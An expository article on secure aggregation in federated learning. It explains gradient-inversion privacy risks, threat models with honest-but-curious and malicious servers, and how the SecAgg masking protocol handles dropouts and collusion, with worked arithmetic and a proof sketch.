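# Secure aggregation and homomorphic encryption in collaborative training: guarantees, costs and limits against malicious participants

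## Collaborative training and why updates need protection

Federated learning lets many parties, such as phones, hospitals or banks, train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. A central server sends them the current model, each party trains it on its own data and sends back an update, and the server merges the updates. An update can reveal some of the private data it was computed from.

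Secure aggregation and homomorphic encryption are cryptographic answers to this problem. Secure aggregation is a protocol that gives the server the sum of the contributions and nothing else about them. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add numbers while they remain encrypted, is one way to build such a protocol. The parties that hold data are the participants (called clients in many papers). In each training round, a participant sends an update, a long vector with one entry for each adjustable weight in the model.

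### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term federated learning at Google, together with an algorithm they named federated averaging. Write w for the model's weights. In each round the server picks n participants and sends w to all of them. Participant i starts from w and takes several steps of gradient descent on its own data, where each step shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the model's error on a few examples. It ends at new weights w_i, and its update is the difference x_i = w_i − w. If m_i is the number of training examples that participant i holds, the server computes

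w_new = w + (m_1·x_1 + … + m_n·x_n) / (m_1 + … + m_n)

and the next round starts from w_new.

The formula needs only sums over the participants' updates. If each participant multiplies its update by m_i and attaches m_i as an extra entry before sending it, a single vector sum gives the server everything it needs. No step of the training requires seeing any individual x_i, so secure aggregation can work without changing the result.

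The local steps reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with the older method, in which every participant sends a gradient after each step. The older method is the simplest case to analyse. A participant that takes one step sends x_i = −η·g_i, where g_i is the gradient on its data and η is a step size that the server knows, so anyone who sees the update can recover the gradient.

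### Phones and institutions

The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cross-device training, where the participants are phones or other small devices, from cross-silo training, where they are organisations, or data centres in different regions.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | up to 10 billion | typically 2 to 100 |
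| Availability | a fraction at any time, varying over the day | almost always online |
| Failures during a round | 5% or more | relatively few |
| Memory between rounds | usually none, since most devices take part once | participants keep keys and other state |
| Identity | the server cannot call up a particular device | each participant has a known name |
| Main bottleneck | usually communication | computation or communication |

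By 2019 Google was using cross-device training in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple was using it in its QuickType keyboard and the voice classifier for "Hey Siri". Cross-silo training had been proposed for reinsurance risk, drug discovery and medical records. A typical training job on phones selects 50 to 5,000 devices per round and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

The choice of cryptography depends on these numbers. In a round of 1,000 phones, 50 or more may drop out before the end, so the protocol must be able to finish without them. The phones also start with no shared keys. Ten hospitals can set up keys once and reuse them, and they can rerun a failed round. They can probably tolerate slower cryptography too. But small groups give each participant less protection. When three banks train together, each bank's update is hidden among only two others.

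### What an update reveals

The averaging formula does not depend on who sent which update, so McMahan and colleagues suggested that participants could send theirs without identifying metadata, for instance over the Tor network. This hides the sender's address, but the contents of the update may still identify the sender. They note in a footnote that if a language model takes as input a simple list of which words occur, the gradient is non-zero exactly at the words the user has typed. If users type their own name and street, the update reveals those words too.

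*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) likewise warns that a server can sometimes learn individual words from a user's most recent update. If the server saw only the sum of the group's updates, it would learn that someone in the group typed the word, but not who.

Deeper networks mix the data more thoroughly, and for years most people assumed that their gradients were safe to share. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed otherwise with the first full gradient inversion. The attacker knows the model weights w and has observed a gradient g. They start with random noise as a guess at the data, compute the gradient which that guess would have produced, and adjust the guess to shrink the gap between the two gradients:

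find the data x′ and label y′ that minimise ‖∇loss(x′, y′; w) − g‖²

This reverses ordinary training by holding the weights fixed and optimising the data. When the gradients match, the guess is usually close to the real data. Zhu and colleagues recovered small photographs almost pixel for pixel, and sentences from a conference web page with only a few wrong word fragments. Their set-up favoured the attacker, though. The networks had random, untrained weights, and they had modified the image network (smoother activation functions, no strides) so that the optimisation would run.

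For some layers, an attacker can recover the input without a search. In a fully connected layer, a single example contributes its input multiplied by some number to a neuron's weight gradient, and that same number to the neuron's bias gradient, so dividing the first by the second gives the input. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the attacks that use this fact. When a participant computes its gradient over a batch of examples, the division gives only a weighted blend of their inputs, which is one reason large batches offer protection. The paper also shows that a server that sends out specially chosen weights can get around the blending and recover rows of a table exactly, even from large batches.

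A server that only watches can now use inversion to recover text rather well when batches are small. In *FedSpy-LLM*, Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026) attacked language models during fine-tuning, with the training data divided among 100 participants. They scored the recovered text by its word overlap with the original, where 100 is a perfect match. On clinical notes from a hospital database, with the language model BERT, the overlap was 86.6 for a batch of one note and 50.9 for a batch of eight. With GPT-2 it fell from 77.0 at a batch of 16 to 20.2 at 128. At that size the overlap in pairs of neighbouring words was only 7.6, so the recovered text was closer to scattered words than to readable notes, though those words could still include a name or a diagnosis.

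The results for images are different. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker a batch of one image and the correct label, but the attack still mostly failed. Of five modern image classifiers at standard resolution, only Swin-T yielded a reconstruction with recognisable structure. Small design choices had a large effect. On one older network, moving the normalisation step from before each convolution to after it was enough to defeat the attack. The study does not cover attackers who use a generative model trained on similar pictures, servers that tamper with the model, or data other than images, so it does not show that a hospital training on text or tables is safe.

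The uncertainty affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could extract, and the project was not extended.

The risk of sending an unprotected update therefore depends on the model, the batch size, the kind of data and the ingenuity of present and future attackers. A participant can't easily judge these factors. Hiding x_i from the server removes the need to do so for the individual update, but the sum can still reveal training data. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026), one participant recovered up to 80.2% of the others' sentences exactly from an averaged update, although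 recovery fell towards zero as the average included more text.

### Who the attacker is

Calling a protocol secure means little without specifying the attacker. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. In practice, this attacker is an administrator with full access to the machine who reads data but changes nothing, or a thief who later copies the server's logs.

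A malicious server may do anything, including sending different models to different participants, pretending that some have dropped out, or inventing participants. A proof of security against an honest-but-curious server does not apply to a malicious one, and much of the research on secure aggregation deals with the gap between these two threat models.

Participants can also attack. An honest-but-curious participant sees every model that the server sends it, and can subtract one round's model from the next to obtain the averaged update. A malicious participant can also send any update, including one designed to damage the model or plant a behaviour in it (poisoning). *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) adds the Sybil attack, in which one party registers under many identities to gain more weight in the training.

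Collusion means that several of these parties pool their secrets and messages. Avent and colleagues give a typical formulation, in which an adversary observes everything on the server and controls up to a fraction γ of the participants. Protocols set a limit on γ, beyond which the guarantee weakens or disappears. The appropriate limit depends on the setting, because controlling a third of the phones in a random sample requires a very large number of phones, while controlling a third of a group of three banks requires only one bank.

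### The cryptographic tools

Most of the protocols draw on the same few tools.

Cryptographic protocols usually compute with whole numbers from 0 to R − 1 and wrap around at R. With R = 100, for example, 70 + 50 gives 20. Updates consist of fractions, so a participant first clips each entry to an agreed range, multiplies it by a fixed scale and rounds. At a scale of 1,000, the entry 0.1374 becomes 137. A negative result such as −3 is stored as R − 3. R has to be larger than any sum that can occur, or the total wraps around and is wrong. For 1,024 participants with 16-bit entries, R has to be about 2^26.

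The wrap-around also makes it possible to hide a number completely. If you add a random number drawn uniformly from 0 to R − 1 to a secret, the result is equally likely to be any value in that range, whatever the secret was. With R = 100, a server that receives 15 cannot tell whether the secret was 30 and the random number 85, or the secret was 60 and the random number 55. A mask is a vector of such random numbers, one for each entry of the update.

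Shamir secret sharing splits a secret into n shares so that any t of them can rebuild it, while t − 1 reveal nothing. For t = 2, the shares are points on a straight line whose height at zero is the secret. If the secret is 5 and the line is 5 + 3z, the shares at z = 1, 2 and 3 are 8, 11 and 14. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret. Larger thresholds use polynomials of degree t − 1, and real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime. A phone that may lose its connection can give shares of its keys to the other participants, so that any t of them can finish its part if it drops out.

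Phones generally cannot connect to each other directly, so the server relays their messages. Diffie-Hellman key agreement lets two phones establish a shared secret through the server without revealing it. Both know a public element g of a mathematical group in which raising g to a power is easy but finding the power from the result is infeasible. One phone picks a secret a and publishes g^a, and the other picks b and publishes g^b. Each raises the other's published value to its own secret power, which gives both g^(ab). The server sees g^a and g^b, and security rests on the assumption that it cannot distinguish g^(ab) from a random element of the group. The phones hash g^(ab) into a key, which they can also use to encrypt messages to each other.

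A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long vector that no feasible computation can distinguish from a truly random one. The same seed always gives the same vector, so two participants who agree on a seed of a few dozen bytes can each compute the same mask with millions of entries without sending it.

A relaying server could replace the phones' public numbers with its own and intercept every exchange between them. Digital signatures prevent this. A participant signs a message with a private key, anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and nobody else can produce it. The check is reliable only if each public key is tied to a real participant. A public-key infrastructure ties them together through a registry where each party can enter a key only for itself. Bonawitz and colleagues require one in the malicious case, because otherwise the server could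 simulate any number of participants.

Zero-knowledge proofs address dishonest participants by letting one party convince another that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. For example, a participant could prove that every entry of a hidden update lies between −1 and 1. If the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of passing the check. Avent and colleagues reported in 2019 that such proofs could be as short as a few hundred bytes and take milliseconds to verify, however large the statement. Producing the proof takes much more computation, and in federated learning the phone would have to do it for an update that may have millions of entries.

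## What "the server learns only the sum" means

Cryptographers define this guarantee by comparing the real protocol with an imaginary one, called an ideal functionality, that relies on a trusted party. *Distributed HDMM* (Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which each participant sends its vector x_i to the trusted party, which sends the sum x_1 + … + x_n to the server. The server receives nothing else, and the participants receive nothing. The real protocol has no trusted party, and it counts as secure if an attacker gains no more from it than from the ideal functionality.

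Even in the ideal version, a dishonest participant can send the trusted party any vector, or none at all. A malicious server could also submit vectors in the names of honest participants, so participants in *TAPAS* (2026) sign their messages.

The trusted party can't wait for a phone that has lost its connection. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) models dropouts by letting the attacker, who controls the server and some of the participants, name further participants to leave out. If the number of missing participants stays within an agreed limit, the trusted party gives the attacker the sum of the remaining honest vectors. Otherwise it stops and releases nothing. Suppose that 1,000 phones take part, 100 of them collude with the server, and the limit on dropouts is 200. The attacker then receives the sum of at least 700 honest updates and can influence which ones are included.

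### The simulation test

Proving directly that an attacker learns "nothing else" is hard, because nobody can list everything an attacker might work out from a set of messages. The standard proof instead uses a simulator, an algorithm that receives only what the ideal version would give the attacker and must produce a fake record of the protocol. If no feasible computation can tell fake records from real ones, the real messages were of no use beyond the sum, because anything the attacker could compute from them could also be computed by running the simulator.

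Suppose three participants hold the numbers 30, 20 and 10, in arithmetic that wraps around at 100. Each adds a mask before sending, and the three masks cancel in the sum. The server might receive 71, 5 and 84, which add up to 160, or 60 after wrapping around. A simulator that knows only the total can draw two numbers at random, say 12 and 93, and then choose 55 to make the total 60 again. Bonawitz and colleagues use a lemma that such masked values are uniformly random except that they must have the right sum, so the real and simulated triples have the same distribution. The server therefore can't tell whether the inputs were 30, 20 and 10 or 0, 59 and 1.

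Their theorem for the complete protocol concerns an honest-but-curious server that colludes with fewer than t participants, where t is the number needed to rebuild a shared secret. The attacker's view consists of these parties' updates, random choices and incoming messages. Given only the colluders' updates and the sum of everyone else's, the simulator produces a view that no feasible computation can distinguish from the real one. When too many participants drop out for the protocol to finish, the simulator doesn't need the sum, so a failed round reveals nothing about the honest updates. Participants who collude without the server also learn nothing about the others' updates while the protocol runs, because no message they receive depends on those updates. The simulator can therefore replace those updates with zeros.

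*The Capacity of Interactive Secure Summation* (2026) states the guarantee as a condition on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For every coalition of the server with at most T of the K participants, the condition is, in words:

I(all updates ; messages the coalition receives | the sum, the coalition's own updates and random numbers) = 0

The messages give the coalition no information about the other updates beyond what it can infer from the sum and its own data, even if it has unlimited computing power. The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues has a weaker guarantee because participants derive the masks from Diffie-Hellman keys, which a sufficiently powerful computer could break.

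### Aggregator obliviousness and aggregate integrity

*Privacy-Preserving Aggregation of Time-Series Data* (Shi, Chan and colleagues, 2011) introduced aggregator obliviousness, the term for the confidentiality guarantee in secure aggregation research, for applications such as smart electricity meters. The paper defines it through a game. The attacker may compromise participants and ask for encryptions of chosen values. The attacker then picks a set of honest participants and writes down two lists of values for them, for example 30, 20, 10 and 5, 5, 50. A referee flips a coin to choose one list, encrypts it and gives the attacker the ciphertexts. The scheme is aggregator oblivious if no feasible attacker can do noticeably better than chance at guessing which list was encrypted.

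An attacker who holds the server's decryption key and knows everyone else's values can always work out the honest group's total, so in that case the two lists must have equal sums. Otherwise the lists may differ in any way, so an attacker who lacks even one participant's ciphertext must learn nothing, not even a partial sum over the others. Shi and colleagues' scheme meets the definition only if each honest participant encrypts once per time period, since two ciphertexts from the same period would reveal the difference between the two values.

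*Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) restates the definition without the game. An honest-but-curious server learns only what it can infer from the sum. Participants who collude without the server learn nothing about the sum or the honest updates. If some participants share their inputs with the server, the group learns only what it can infer from the sum and those inputs.

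*SoK* (2023), a survey by Mansouri, Önen and colleagues, defines aggregate integrity for parties that break the rules. A malicious server must not be able to give participants a false sum without their noticing. Malicious participants must not be able to move the result significantly away from the sum of the honest inputs, provided enough honest participants take part. Mansouri and colleagues expect a protocol for the malicious setting to satisfy both definitions.

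Aggregate integrity is much harder to achieve, partly because a plain sum gives every participant unlimited influence. If the honest updates add up to 3 in some entry and a malicious participant submits 1,000, the total is 1,003, even though everyone has followed the protocol's steps and the server has added correctly. Preventing this requires a check on the inputs. Participants also need a way to verify the server's arithmetic if they are to catch a false sum. The definition also does not specify how large a shift counts as "significant". Morona-Mínguez and colleagues conclude that sums and averages are poorly suited to settings with malicious participants, and they prove their own protocol secure only when all parties are honest-but-curious.

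### Does the server need to see the sum?

Under aggregator obliviousness, the server learns the sum but the participants do not. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues observe that federated learning needs nearly the opposite, because the participants need the averaged model to continue training, while the server only has to coordinate them. They trace the mismatch to wireless sensor networks, where secure aggregation began. A sensor reports to a base station and has no use for the average, and protocols for federated learning kept this one-way design.

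Each sum the server sees lets it infer more about the training data. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues therefore propose a definition in which the participants receive the average, and the server receives it only when there is a reason, such as at the end of training. Under this definition, an attacker may control up to L − 1 of the L participants, and possibly the server, but must learn nothing about the honest updates beyond what follows from the inputs of the parties it controls and the outputs they see.

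This would suit ten hospitals, which can keep the keys and decrypt the average themselves, though they lose the benefit as soon as one of them passes the average to the server. It suits phones less well because most take part only once, so someone has to store the current model and send it to each new group. If the server can't read the model, every new phone needs a key to it, and the server can get that key by enrolling a phone of its own.

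### Four properties that people run together

Calling an aggregation protocol secure can mean any of four things: the inputs stay confidential, the sum is correct, a result is available, or the sum itself reveals little about anyone. A protocol can keep the inputs confidential without providing the other three. In an extreme case, if all participants sent the server random numbers unrelated to their data, the inputs would be perfectly confidential but the total would be meaningless.

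Real protocols have the same gap in milder forms. Bonawitz and colleagues state that they show only input privacy against malicious parties, and that also guaranteeing correctness and availability is much harder. Their simulator has to reproduce what the attacker sees, whereas the traditional definition of secure computation also compares the honest parties' results and so covers correctness.

With a single server, correctness depends on the server, because it can announce any result. Sedimo and colleagues accept this limitation in their own protocol. They argue that it matches practice, where a company collecting statistics from many customers wants an accurate result for its own business, and the customers mainly want protection from the company. This describes a keyboard maker and its users fairly well, but the argument is less convincing for a group of banks that rely on an outside firm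 to run the server and all plan to use the model. A server operator willing to break the protocol to read somebody's data may also be willing to spoil a round of training to do so.

Participants can also make the sum wrong. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, they can submit values outside the agreed range or pass on false key shares. The server can detect an obviously broken total and repeat the round with other participants, but a participant who only doubled their update would be hard to detect.

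A malicious participant can prevent the server from getting any sum by sending malformed messages that cause enough of the others to abort. Ma and colleagues distinguish this problem from ordinary dropouts. Dropout resilience means that if some participants drop out but everyone otherwise follows the protocol, the server still obtains a sum that includes everyone who stayed online. Robustness means that an honest server obtains a sum whatever the malicious participants do, although they can still choose their own inputs. A robust protocol that also limits them to a set of permitted inputs has disruption resistance. The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues tolerates many dropouts but is not robust.

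Confidentiality does not limit what the sum reveals, because the simulator is given the sum. Shi and colleagues addressed this separately. Besides aggregator obliviousness, they required a form of differential privacy, which uses added noise to limit how much one person's data can change the distribution of what is released. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues make the same distinction, between input privacy and output privacy, and deal only with input privacy.

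Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022) point out in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* that standard threat models for secure computation don't cover what the result itself reveals. They study this problem using average salaries. If two colleagues compute their average salary with a perfectly secure protocol, each can double the average and subtract their own pay to find the other's.

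### When the sum is one person's update

The same subtraction works on model updates. If two hospitals train together and the second colludes with the server, the server can subtract x_2 from x_1 + x_2 to get x_1. The protocol still meets the definitions above, because the simulator receives the colluder's input and the sum of the honest inputs, which here is just x_1. In the game of Shi and colleagues, two single-entry lists with the same sum are identical, so the attacker has nothing to guess. Even a protocol in which the honest hospital sent its update unencrypted would satisfy the definitions here.

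Even if the server is honest, two hospitals training together can each find the other's update, because both receive the new model and can subtract their own contribution. *The Capacity of Interactive Secure Summation* describes it as harmless for participants to learn the sum in federated learning, because the server returns the aggregate to all of them anyway. The protocol does reveal nothing beyond that aggregate, but with only two participants the aggregate is enough to expose an update.

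Larger groups face the same difficulty if enough of their members collude. When n − 1 of n participants pool their data with the server, they can subtract their own updates from the sum and recover the last person's. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues prove their protocol secure against a server and up to L − 1 of L participants, but if L − 1 participants collude and see the average, the remaining update has no protection. The theorem is useful against smaller coalitions. If eight of ten hospitals collude, they learn the sum of the two honest updates but nothing about how it divides between them.

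*The Capacity of Interactive Secure Summation* allows at most K − 2 colluders among K participants, which excludes the case where the guarantee protects nothing. If the participants aggregate among themselves without a server, each of them also receives the sum, and the limit falls to K − 3. *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Passive Collusion Resilience* (2025) explains that a recipient and its colluders must leave at least two participants outside their group. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Networks* (2026) gives an example with three participants, where the limit is zero and any two who collude can work out the third's input.

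Bonawitz and colleagues address the problem by guaranteeing that the sum includes a minimum number of honest updates. For a group of 1,000 in which up to 333 members may collude with the server, their rule sets the threshold t at 667, so the sum contains at least 334 honest updates.

A minimum number of participants is not enough to protect an update, because an update is safe inside a sum only if the attacker is uncertain about the rest of the sum. Colluders remove that uncertainty by sharing their inputs, but it can also be missing when nobody colludes. If 1,000 honest people take part and 999 of them submit a vector of zeros, the server receives the remaining person's complete update. The protocol still meets its security definition, because the simulator is given this update as "the sum" and can reproduce the server's view from it.

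Bonawitz and colleagues note that this case corresponds to an older technique, the dining cryptographers network, in which one participant sends a message, everyone else sends zero, and the recipients can read the message without learning who sent it. Secure aggregation likewise hides which participant sent the non-zero update, but this does little to protect the sender if the update reveals their name and street.

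Ordinary training can produce the same effect in parts of an update, such as the word-specific weights of a simple language model. If only one of 1,000 people has typed a rare surname, the other 999 contribute zeros for that surname's weights, so the sum equals that person's exact values. A malicious server can produce this effect across the whole update by manipulating the models it sends out.

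## Masks that cancel in the sum

SecAgg, the 2017 protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues, hides each update under random masks that cancel when the server adds the masked updates together. *DisAgg* (2026) describes it as the first practical protocol for secure aggregation, and many later protocols keep its basic design. The simpler of its two versions protects against an honest-but-curious server and omits the signatures and extra round of checks needed against a malicious one.

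*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, an earlier workshop paper by Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), starts with a scheme that works only if nobody drops out. It then builds up the full protocol through additions that each fix a specific failure.

### Pairwise masks

Number the participants from 1 to n. Every pair u and v, with u < v, agrees on a random vector s_uv that the server doesn't know. Participant u adds it to their update and participant v subtracts it. Participant u therefore sends

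y_u = x_u + (sum of s_uv over all v > u) − (sum of s_vu over all v < u)  (mod R)

where "mod R" means that the arithmetic wraps around at R. Each mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum of all the y_u equals the sum of all the x_u.

Suppose R is 100 and three participants hold the inputs 5, 11 and 20. Their pairwise masks are s_12 = 37, s_13 = 64 and s_23 = 81.

| Participant | Input | Masks | Result | Message to the server |
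|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | + 37 + 64 | 106 | 6 |
| 2 | 11 | − 37 + 81 | 55 | 55 |
| 3 | 20 | − 64 − 81 | −125 | 75 |

The server adds 6, 55 and 75 to get 136, which wraps around to 36, the sum of the inputs. The inputs 0, 0 and 36, which have the same total, would have produced the same three messages if the masks had been s_12 = 0, s_13 = 6 and s_23 = 55.

If participant 1 colludes with the server, they know the masks 37 and 64 and can remove them from the other messages. This leaves 92 from participant 2 and 39 from participant 3. The mask 81 still hides the two individual inputs, so the colluders learn only that these inputs add up to 31. They could have worked this out from the total and participant 1's input.

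In real training R is much larger. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) uses masks of this kind to train a model on recordings of brain activity, with up to 70 simulated hospitals. It limits the length of each update, then shifts and converts the entries to whole numbers from 0 to 2^22 − 1. Each entry in the sum of 70 such updates can reach about 294 million, far below the limit of about 4.3 billion set by R = 2^32.

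Agreeing on the masks directly would require far too much communication. A mask for a million 26-bit entries takes up about 3 megabytes, so in a group of 1,000 each participant would have to agree on more than 3 gigabytes of random numbers with the others. Bonawitz and colleagues replace the masks with short seeds. Each participant publishes one Diffie-Hellman public key, and every pair of participants u and v derives a shared seed s_uv from its two keys. A pseudorandom generator G then expands this seed into the full mask G(s_uv).

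### When a participant drops out

Suppose participant 3 loses its connection before sending anything. The server holds 6 and 55, which add up to 61, but the two remaining inputs add up to 16. The masks 64 and 81 are still in the total because participant 3 never subtracted them. If the server can obtain these two masks, it can subtract them itself, which gives 61 − 64 − 81 = −84, and this wraps around to 16.

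The server could ask participants 1 and 2 for the seeds they share with participant 3. But on a phone network, another participant may drop out before answering, and the server would then need that participant's seeds too. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, recovery takes as many rounds as there are participants.

An older protocol for smart electricity meters, by Gergely Ács and Claude Castelluccia, has a recovery round in which each remaining participant sends the sum of its leftover masks, hidden under a further mask of its own. If anyone drops out during that round, the protocol can't continue, and repeating the round could expose the remaining participants' data. The recovery message is also about as long as the update, which makes further dropouts more likely.

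Bonawitz and colleagues instead have each participant prepare for dropouts before sending any masked update, by splitting its private masking key into Shamir shares and giving one to each of the others. If a participant drops out, any t of the others can send the server their shares of its key. The server rebuilds the key and combines it with the other participants' public keys, which it already has, to regenerate all of the missing participant's seeds and masks. In the example, participant 3's key yields both 64 and 81. Recovery still works if more participants drop out while it is under way, as long as t remain.

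### Late messages

This repair can expose the input of a participant who is slow but has not dropped out. Suppose the server reaches its time limit, concludes that participant 3 has gone and collects the shares of its key. A second later, participant 3's message, 75, arrives. The server now knows the masks 64 and 81, so it adds them back and gets 220, which wraps around to participant 3's input, 20.

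The server has followed every step of the protocol, so the scheme fails even against an honest-but-curious server. An operator could promise to discard late messages, but the participants' privacy would then rest on that promise, and anyone who gained access to the server's incoming traffic could still read the input. A malicious server could do the same without a slow phone, by receiving the message on time and claiming that it had not arrived.

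To prevent this, each participant u also picks a random seed b_u of its own and adds the mask G(b_u) to its update. The complete formula is

y_u = x_u + G(b_u) + (sum of G(s_uv) over all v > u) − (sum of G(s_vu) over all v < u)  (mod R)

Each participant gives the others shares of both b_u and its private masking key. If participant 3's self-mask is 23, its message becomes 98 instead of 75. If this message arrives late, the server adds back 64 and 81 and gets 243, which wraps around to 43. Since the server doesn't know the self-mask, 43 is consistent with every possible input.

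The server also needs the self-masks of the participants who finished, because those masks do not cancel in the sum. For each participant, it therefore requests from the others either shares of the self-mask seed, if the masked update arrived, or shares of the private masking key, if it did not. An honest participant never reveals both kinds of share for the same person, because a server that recovered both secrets could remove every mask from that person's update.

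Each phone needs both kinds of mask because no one can predict whether its message will arrive in time to be included in the sum. An included update loses its self-mask, but the pairwise masks shared with other included participants still hide it. If the update is left out, it loses the pairwise masks and only the self-mask hides it.

### The four rounds

The honest-but-curious version has four rounds, and all messages between participants pass through the server.

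1. Each participant generates two Diffie-Hellman key pairs, one for encryption and one for masks, and sends the public keys to the server. Once the server has keys from at least t participants, it forwards the full list to all of them.
2. Each participant picks a self-mask seed, splits this seed and its private masking key into shares, and encrypts one share of each for every other participant. The server delivers the encrypted shares.
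3. Each participant computes its masked update y_u, using pairwise masks only with the participants whose shares it has received, and sends the result.
4. The server announces whose masked updates arrived. If the list has fewer than t names, the participants stop. Otherwise each of them sends a share of the self-mask seed for every name on the list and a share of the private masking key for everyone who shared keys but is missing from it. With t shares of each secret, the server removes the remaining masks.

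Flower is a current federated learning framework, and its documentation, *Secure Aggregation Protocols*, lists nearly the same stages: setup, share keys, collect masked vectors and unmask.

In a run of the example through all four rounds, participants 1 and 2 have the self-masks 50 and 18, so their messages are 56 and 73. Participant 3 drops out after distributing its shares. The two messages add up to 129, which wraps around to 29. From the shares that participants 1 and 2 send, the server recovers the self-masks 50 and 18 and the pairwise masks 64 and 81. Subtracting all four from 29 gives −184, which wraps around to 16.

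At that point the server can subtract the self-mask 50 and the pairwise mask 64 from participant 1's message, 56, to get −58, which wraps around to 42. This is still the input 5 plus the mask 37, which only participants 1 and 2 know. The same mask protects participant 2's input, so the server can't separate the two inputs.

The effect of a dropout depends on when the phone leaves. If it leaves before distributing its shares, the others never include a mask for it, so there is nothing to correct. If it leaves after distributing its shares but before sending its masked update, the server has to rebuild the phone's private key and recompute the mask it shared with each remaining participant. This case takes the most computation. If it leaves after sending the masked update, the update still counts, and the others supply the shares that reveal the phone's self-mask. The server needs answers from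 t participants in the last round, so the aggregation can still fail if too many leave late.

The encryption keys have to be separate from the masking keys because the server may obtain a participant's private masking key. If the same key also protected the shares, the server could decrypt the messages it had relayed for a missing participant and collect the shares of that participant's self-mask seed. It could then unmask the participant's update if it arrived late.

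Participants also need new secrets for every round of training. *LERNA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2023) explains that if they kept the old ones, a dropout in a later round could expose an update from an earlier one. If participant 3 finishes Monday's round, the server learns its self-mask seed. If participant 3 then reuses its secrets on Tuesday and drops out, the server also learns its private masking key. The server can then unmask Monday's message, even though nobody broke the rule within either round.

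Even without a dropout, using the same masks twice would reveal how an update had changed. If participant 3 sent 98 for the input 20 and later sent 4 for another input, the server could subtract the first message from the second, get −94, which equals 6 modulo 100, and conclude that the input had risen by 6.

Fresh keys also limit the damage from a later break-in. Bonawitz and colleagues (2016) state that an attacker who compromises the server after the key exchange gains nothing, even with complete logs of the earlier messages.

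### The theorem

The theorem outlined earlier, for an honest-but-curious server with fewer than t colluders, can now be stated exactly. Let C be the colluding participants and A the set of participants whose masked updates arrived. Define

z = the sum of x_u over everyone in A but not in C, if A has at least t members

z = nothing, if A has fewer than t members

A simulator given only z, the colluders' own updates, and the record of who dropped out in which round can produce a view that no feasible computation can distinguish from the real one. The server and its colluders therefore learn nothing about the other updates beyond z.

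Secure aggregation conceals only the contents of each participant's update. The record of dropouts still shows who took part, so an observer at the server can see, for example, that a certain hospital joined on Tuesday and left before the third round.

Secret sharing limits how many colluders the protocol can tolerate. If t participants collude, they hold enough shares of everybody's self-mask seed and private masking key to rebuild both, so the rule about revealing only one kind of share no longer helps. Raising the threshold t makes the protocol tolerate more colluders but fewer dropouts. In a group of 1,000 with t = 667, the round fails if 334 or more participants drop out.

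The threshold should also exceed the expected number of colluders by a wide margin. With t = 667, the theorem still holds against 666 colluders, but z may then be a single person's update.

### Why the masks are enough

The proof starts from the real view of the server and its colluders and changes it in small steps until it no longer depends on any individual honest update. It shows for each step that no feasible computation could detect the change. An attacker who could tell the first version from the last could also tell some two neighbouring versions apart, so no feasible attack can distinguish the first from the last.

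In the following table, "included" participants are honest ones whose masked updates arrived in time, and "missing" participants are honest ones who distributed their shares but did not deliver their masked updates in time.

| Step | Change | Why the attacker can't detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random keys replace the encryption keys that honest participants agreed on with each other | Decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption |
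| 2 | Zeros replace the shares inside the messages encrypted with these keys | Security of the encryption |
| 3 | Shares of zero replace the colluders' shares of missing participants' self-mask seeds | Fewer than t Shamir shares reveal nothing |
| 4 | Truly random vectors replace missing participants' self-masks | Security of the pseudorandom generator |
| 5 | Zeros replace missing participants' updates | A uniformly random mask hides any value |
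| 6 | Shares of zero replace the colluders' shares of included participants' private masking keys | Fewer than t Shamir shares reveal nothing |
| 7 | Random seeds replace the seeds that one included participant agreed on with each of the others | Decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption |
| 8 | Truly random vectors replace the masks made from these seeds | Security of the pseudorandom generator |
| 9 | Random vectors with the correct sum replace the masked values of the included participants | The masks hide everything except the sum |

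The decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption was introduced earlier with key agreement. Steps 3, 5, 6 and 9 don't depend on any unproven assumption. The distributions before and after each of these changes are identical, so even unlimited computing power could not distinguish them.

Steps 3 to 5 deal with late messages. The honest participants never release shares of a missing participant's self-mask seed, so the attacker has only the colluders' shares, which are too few to reveal anything about the seed. The self-mask therefore looks random to the attacker and hides the update. If fewer than t masked updates arrive, the honest participants release no shares at all, and the proof treats every honest participant who distributed shares as missing. After step 5, the attacker's view no longer depends on any honest update, so the simulator can stop there without knowing the sum.

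In a successful round, the included participants' self-masks are no longer secret, so only the pairwise masks can protect them. Step 6 must come before step 7 because the Diffie-Hellman assumption covers attackers who see only public keys and does not apply directly to an attacker who also holds shares of the private keys. The proof therefore first shows that these shares do not help the attacker.

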